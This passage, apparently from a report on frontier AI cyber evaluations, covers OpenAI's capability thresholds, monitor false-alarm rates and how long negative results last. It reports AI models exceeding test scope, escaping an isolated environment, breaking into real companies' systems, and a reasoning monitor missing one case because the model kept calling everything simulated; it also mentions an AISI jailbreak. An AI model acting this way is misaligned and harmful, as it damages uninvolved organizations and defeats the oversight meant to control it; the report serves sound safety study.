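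| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 0 of 4 | Below "High" |
| Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 of 15 | Below "High", but a later model would probably cross soon |
| By Jan 2026 | GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 of 15 | Below "High", but a later model would probably cross soon |
| Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 12 of 15 | Treated as "High" |

OpenAI tested the last three models on the same 15 networks and earlier models on smaller sets. For GPT-5 and later models, it counted a network as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. This standard is lenient, because a model that succeeded in only 5% of attempts on a network would have a 56% chance of being counted as having solved it (1 − 0.95¹⁶). The standard is appropriate for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but it overstates the danger from one who has to stay hidden.

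OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) attributes much of that model's improvement to compaction, which lets a model continue a long task after it has filled its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. The model solved all four of the networks that GPT-5 had failed. But in tests by Irregular, an outside security firm, the new model solved 26 of 41 challenges, while GPT-5 solved 29. Irregular had not had time to experiment much with compaction, which may explain why its results differed from OpenAI's, although it also used different challenges. An auditor who saw only Irregular's results would have concluded that the finding from August still held.

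OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group agreed that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below "High" capability in cybersecurity. It also recommended harder tests, faster work on cyber safeguards, and more care to ensure that outside testers bring out a model's full ability. As safeguards, OpenAI had already trained the model to refuse requests for malware, monitored for misuse, and turned off the model's network access by default.

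OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three tests. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was "High" but classified it that way as a precaution. The model's capture-the-flag score was the same as that of its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, and it scored 90% on CVE-Bench, compared with 87%, a difference of about one challenge out of 34. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below "High" because it was not consistent enough, so the new classification may have depended partly on that one challenge.

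The improvement on simulated networks was clearer. To get into one of them, a model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy of the program, and work out its weakness. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them key details. Irregular's results were again less clear. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of the network attacks and GPT-5.2-Codex in 68%, but the general-purpose GPT-5.2 had succeeded in all of them. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the challenges in Irregular's separate test of multi-stage attacks.

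OpenAI added more safeguards with the new classification. A two-stage monitor now checked conversations, and OpenAI could send risky requests to a less capable model. The company also kept a record of suspicious activity on each account and started a verified-access program. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, still found a single-message jailbreak in about ten hours. It worked on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests when AISI could try each one up to 200 times.

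By July 2026 there was much less room for doubt. OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

### Break-ins during tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found in that review. In each, Claude was trying to solve a capture-the-flag challenge. Claude was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment, which Irregular had built, had an open internet connection.

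In the most serious case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The model used login details from one of those systems to get into a security company's systems. In the remaining case, an internal research model broke into a company's web application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

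In August, Anthropic found a fourth case that the July review had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered outside systems in January. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's confirmation in August, and The Indian Express reported Google's in September, saying that Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

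Anthropic's July account gives only modest evidence of hacking skill. The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex flaws, so the cases do not show that they could break into a well-defended company. But the models completed attacks on real systems without human help, over roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work per run. The two victims Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. The Hugging Face break-in is stronger evidence because it required a previously unknown flaw.

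The cases also provide unusually direct evidence that some safeguards have a real effect. The models had kept their safety training but ran without the classifiers that protect released versions. Anthropic later checked those classifiers against the three cases from its July account and found that the ones on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. The classifiers that screen Claude's actions in Anthropic's coding tool would have blocked two. However, a newer monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model kept writing that everything was simulated.

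The tests were set up carelessly. Nobody had checked every route to the internet beforehand or watched the runs as they happened, and the prompts did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. In July, Anthropic considered the cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. By the end of August, it blamed both poor security and the models' behavior.

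Anthropic changed its view after more detailed tests. It reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger signs that the internet was real, and the model usually continued until the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Even the research model that stopped may have stopped by chance, since it kept attacking in most reruns.

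A case in Britain shows that a model can also exceed the scope of a test when its internet access is deliberate. AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access for a capture-the-flag challenge, which was its normal practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

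Anthropic believes that isolation would still have prevented all four of its own cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) concludes that the places where developers test models without safeguards are less controlled than anyone had assumed. This is a problem because the best way to find out whether a safeguard is vacuous is to test the model without it. Testers who expect a model to fail have little reason to isolate it carefully, so they are least prepared when an old finding turns out to be wrong. They should set up each test as though the model had the capability.

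### What cyber safeguards cost defenders

Security professionals attack systems with permission in order to find weaknesses before criminals do, so many of their requests look malicious. In 2025, refusals were little trouble with OpenAI's models. On Wallace and colleagues' hacking tests, o3 refused 0.7% of the time and gpt-oss never did.

The safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex are more intrusive. OpenAI tested the second stage of its monitor on examples that security experts had labeled by hand. It caught 77.8% of the risky prompts and 88.8% of the risky answers, but most of what it flagged was not risky. The relevant measure is:

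precision = risky items flagged ÷ all items flagged

Precision was 37.1% for prompts and 24.1% for answers, so about 76 of every 100 answers the monitor flagged were false alarms. OpenAI had chosen to catch as many dangerous conversations as possible and acknowledged that the monitor would sometimes block low-risk use.

The examples were deliberately difficult, including borderline requests and attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so precision could be quite different in real use. Ordinary requests are easier to classify, which would raise precision, but risky requests are rarer, which would lower it. These figures also do not measure how much legitimate security work the safeguards block, and there is little public evidence on that.

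Precision may understate the problem for defenders. The monitor screens for "high-risk dual-use" work, such as large-scale scanning and advanced research on software flaws, as well as clearly harmful actions. Flagging a professional who does this work with permission counts as a correct detection, even though blocking that person prevents no harm. False alarms can also help attackers by giving OpenAI's reviewers more alerts to check before they find a real attack.

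OpenAI runs Trusted Access for Cyber, a program for people who test defenses, look for flaws or analyze malware. The program is less restrictive than OpenAI's programs for biologists. Anyone who logs in can use the model's advanced cyber abilities by default, and only people who often do high-risk work have to verify their identity. Even verified users can lose access if they frequently ask for clearly harmful help. OpenAI acknowledges that an attacker might get through the checks, and that people it has banned might return under new identities. Anthropic is stricter with some cyber tasks, which it reserves for vetted users of Mythos 5.1.

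Some critics object that cheaper open models can find some of the same flaws, so these restrictions burden defenders without stopping attackers. The objection is partly right. OpenAI expects powerful cyber abilities to spread quickly and thinks supporting defenders will become central. A weak model can also make up for its lack of skill by trying hundreds of times, at least on public code, where nobody notices the failed attempts.

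But finding a flaw is only one of the three skills OpenAI looks for. A cheap model that spots a flaw may be unable to exploit it or carry the attack further. A fair comparison would also give each model an entire program to search, not just the faulty lines, and would count false alarms. If an open model did as well on that test, blocking searches for flaws would add little protection by today's baseline, though safeguards against automating complete attacks might still be worthwhile.

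### How long a negative result lasts

If a capability grows at a steady rate, a simple formula can roughly estimate how long a negative finding will remain valid. The best-known rate comes from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve to a model's results that shows its chance of success at each task length. The model's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

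*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that those of the best public models have reached up to 27 hours. A year earlier, METR had estimated 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That tenfold increase in 12 months also works out to one doubling every 3.6 months (12 ÷ log₂ 10), but the two estimates are not strictly comparable because METR has since added harder tasks.

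The time left before a model reaches a threshold is:

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current level)

A model at one-eighth of the threshold needs three doublings to reach it. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, this takes about 11 months. The table compares that rate with a doubling time of seven months, which is close to the average from 2019 through 2025.

| Current level | Time left, doubling every 3.6 months | Time left, doubling every 7 months |
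|---|---|---|
| 1/2 of the threshold | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| 1/4 | 7.2 months | 14 months |
| 1/8 | 10.8 months | 21 months |
| 1/32 | 18 months | 35 months |

Even a large margin lasts a surprisingly short time. At the faster rate, a model at 1/32 of the threshold takes only about seven months longer to reach it than one at 1/8. OpenAI's August 2025 finding on cybersecurity held for six months. At these two rates, a model at roughly a third to a half of the threshold would have reached it in that time. This is only an illustration, because nobody measured the cyber threshold in hours, but a model can apparently seem far below a threshold when it is only one or two doublings away.

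The estimate of the current level is often the weakest part of the calculation. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or 4.3 months. The 10.8 months in the example could then be anywhere from about 6.5 to 15. If the same error affected the threshold, it would cancel out, but a threshold based on experts' judgment might not share it.

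A steady doubling time may also be misleading. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer could see little change for a while and then a sudden jump.

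Forecasts based on these measurements can look wrong within weeks. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. The longest measured at that point was about five hours. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her prediction much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR's November figure of 27 hours was close to her original prediction.

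Because of this uncertainty, a developer should plan around the early end of the range. It also needs time to build safeguards, and OpenAI described the work on its cyber safeguards as "months-long". If the threshold could be 6.5 months away and the safeguards take four months to build, the developer has to start building them within about two and a half months of the test.

### Why biology may not follow the software trend

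METR's tasks mostly involve software, and progress on them may not carry over to laboratory biology. Developers improve models partly by rewarding them for correct solutions, which works best when a computer can check each solution quickly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, notes that this training is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the results useful.

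Success at hacking is easy to check, because the model either retrieves the hidden text or does not. A laboratory experiment may take days to show whether cells have grown, and it can fail for many reasons. In addition, a time horizon measures what a model does alone, whereas most biological thresholds concern what a person achieves with a model's help.

Results from the same models support this distinction. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex solved one and a half times as many simulated networks as its predecessor, but did about as well as earlier models on two tests of practical laboratory knowledge. On ProtocolQA, the test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, gpt-oss scored below the median expert in August 2025, and so did every model in OpenAI's comparisons in November 2025 and February 2026. GPT-6 Astra did about as well as the median expert in September 2026. By then, OpenAI's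 cybersecurity rating for its best model had risen from below "High" to "Critical".

Other biological abilities have improved, as rising scores on the Virology Capabilities Test show. Biological work done on a computer, such as designing proteins, may follow the software trend more closely, since programs can check some of it. A developer should therefore estimate a separate rate of improvement for each skill in its threat model. If it has only two or three measurements for a skill, it cannot calculate a reliable expiry date and should retest on a fixed schedule.

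### When to test again

A new model is the most obvious reason to retest, even when it seems to be a minor update. GPT-5.2-Codex solved one fewer simulated network than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but the next version solved four more. A developer extrapolating from the first two results would have expected no change.

New tools can make an existing model more capable, so a developer should also retest when it gives a model web access, longer working memory or specialized software. Compaction, for example, affected how well GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could carry out long attacks. Tools that customers build can also make a model more capable, but the developer may not know about them.

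Testers sometimes learn to get better results from a model even though neither the model nor its tools have changed. If an outside team scores much higher than the developer did, the original result no longer shows that the model lacks the capability. Anyone can improve an open-weight model through further training, so developers of these models have to watch what others do with their old models as well as their new ones.

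The baseline can also change, for example when a strong new open model appears. Defenses also affect how much harm a capability can do. If software companies begin to fix flaws within hours, a model that finds them helps attackers less than it did when fixes took weeks.

Each retest is a chance to decide again whether to keep, narrow or drop the safeguard. If nothing prompts a retest sooner, the early end of the shelf-life estimate can serve as a deadline. For the model at one-eighth of its threshold, that would mean another test within about six months.
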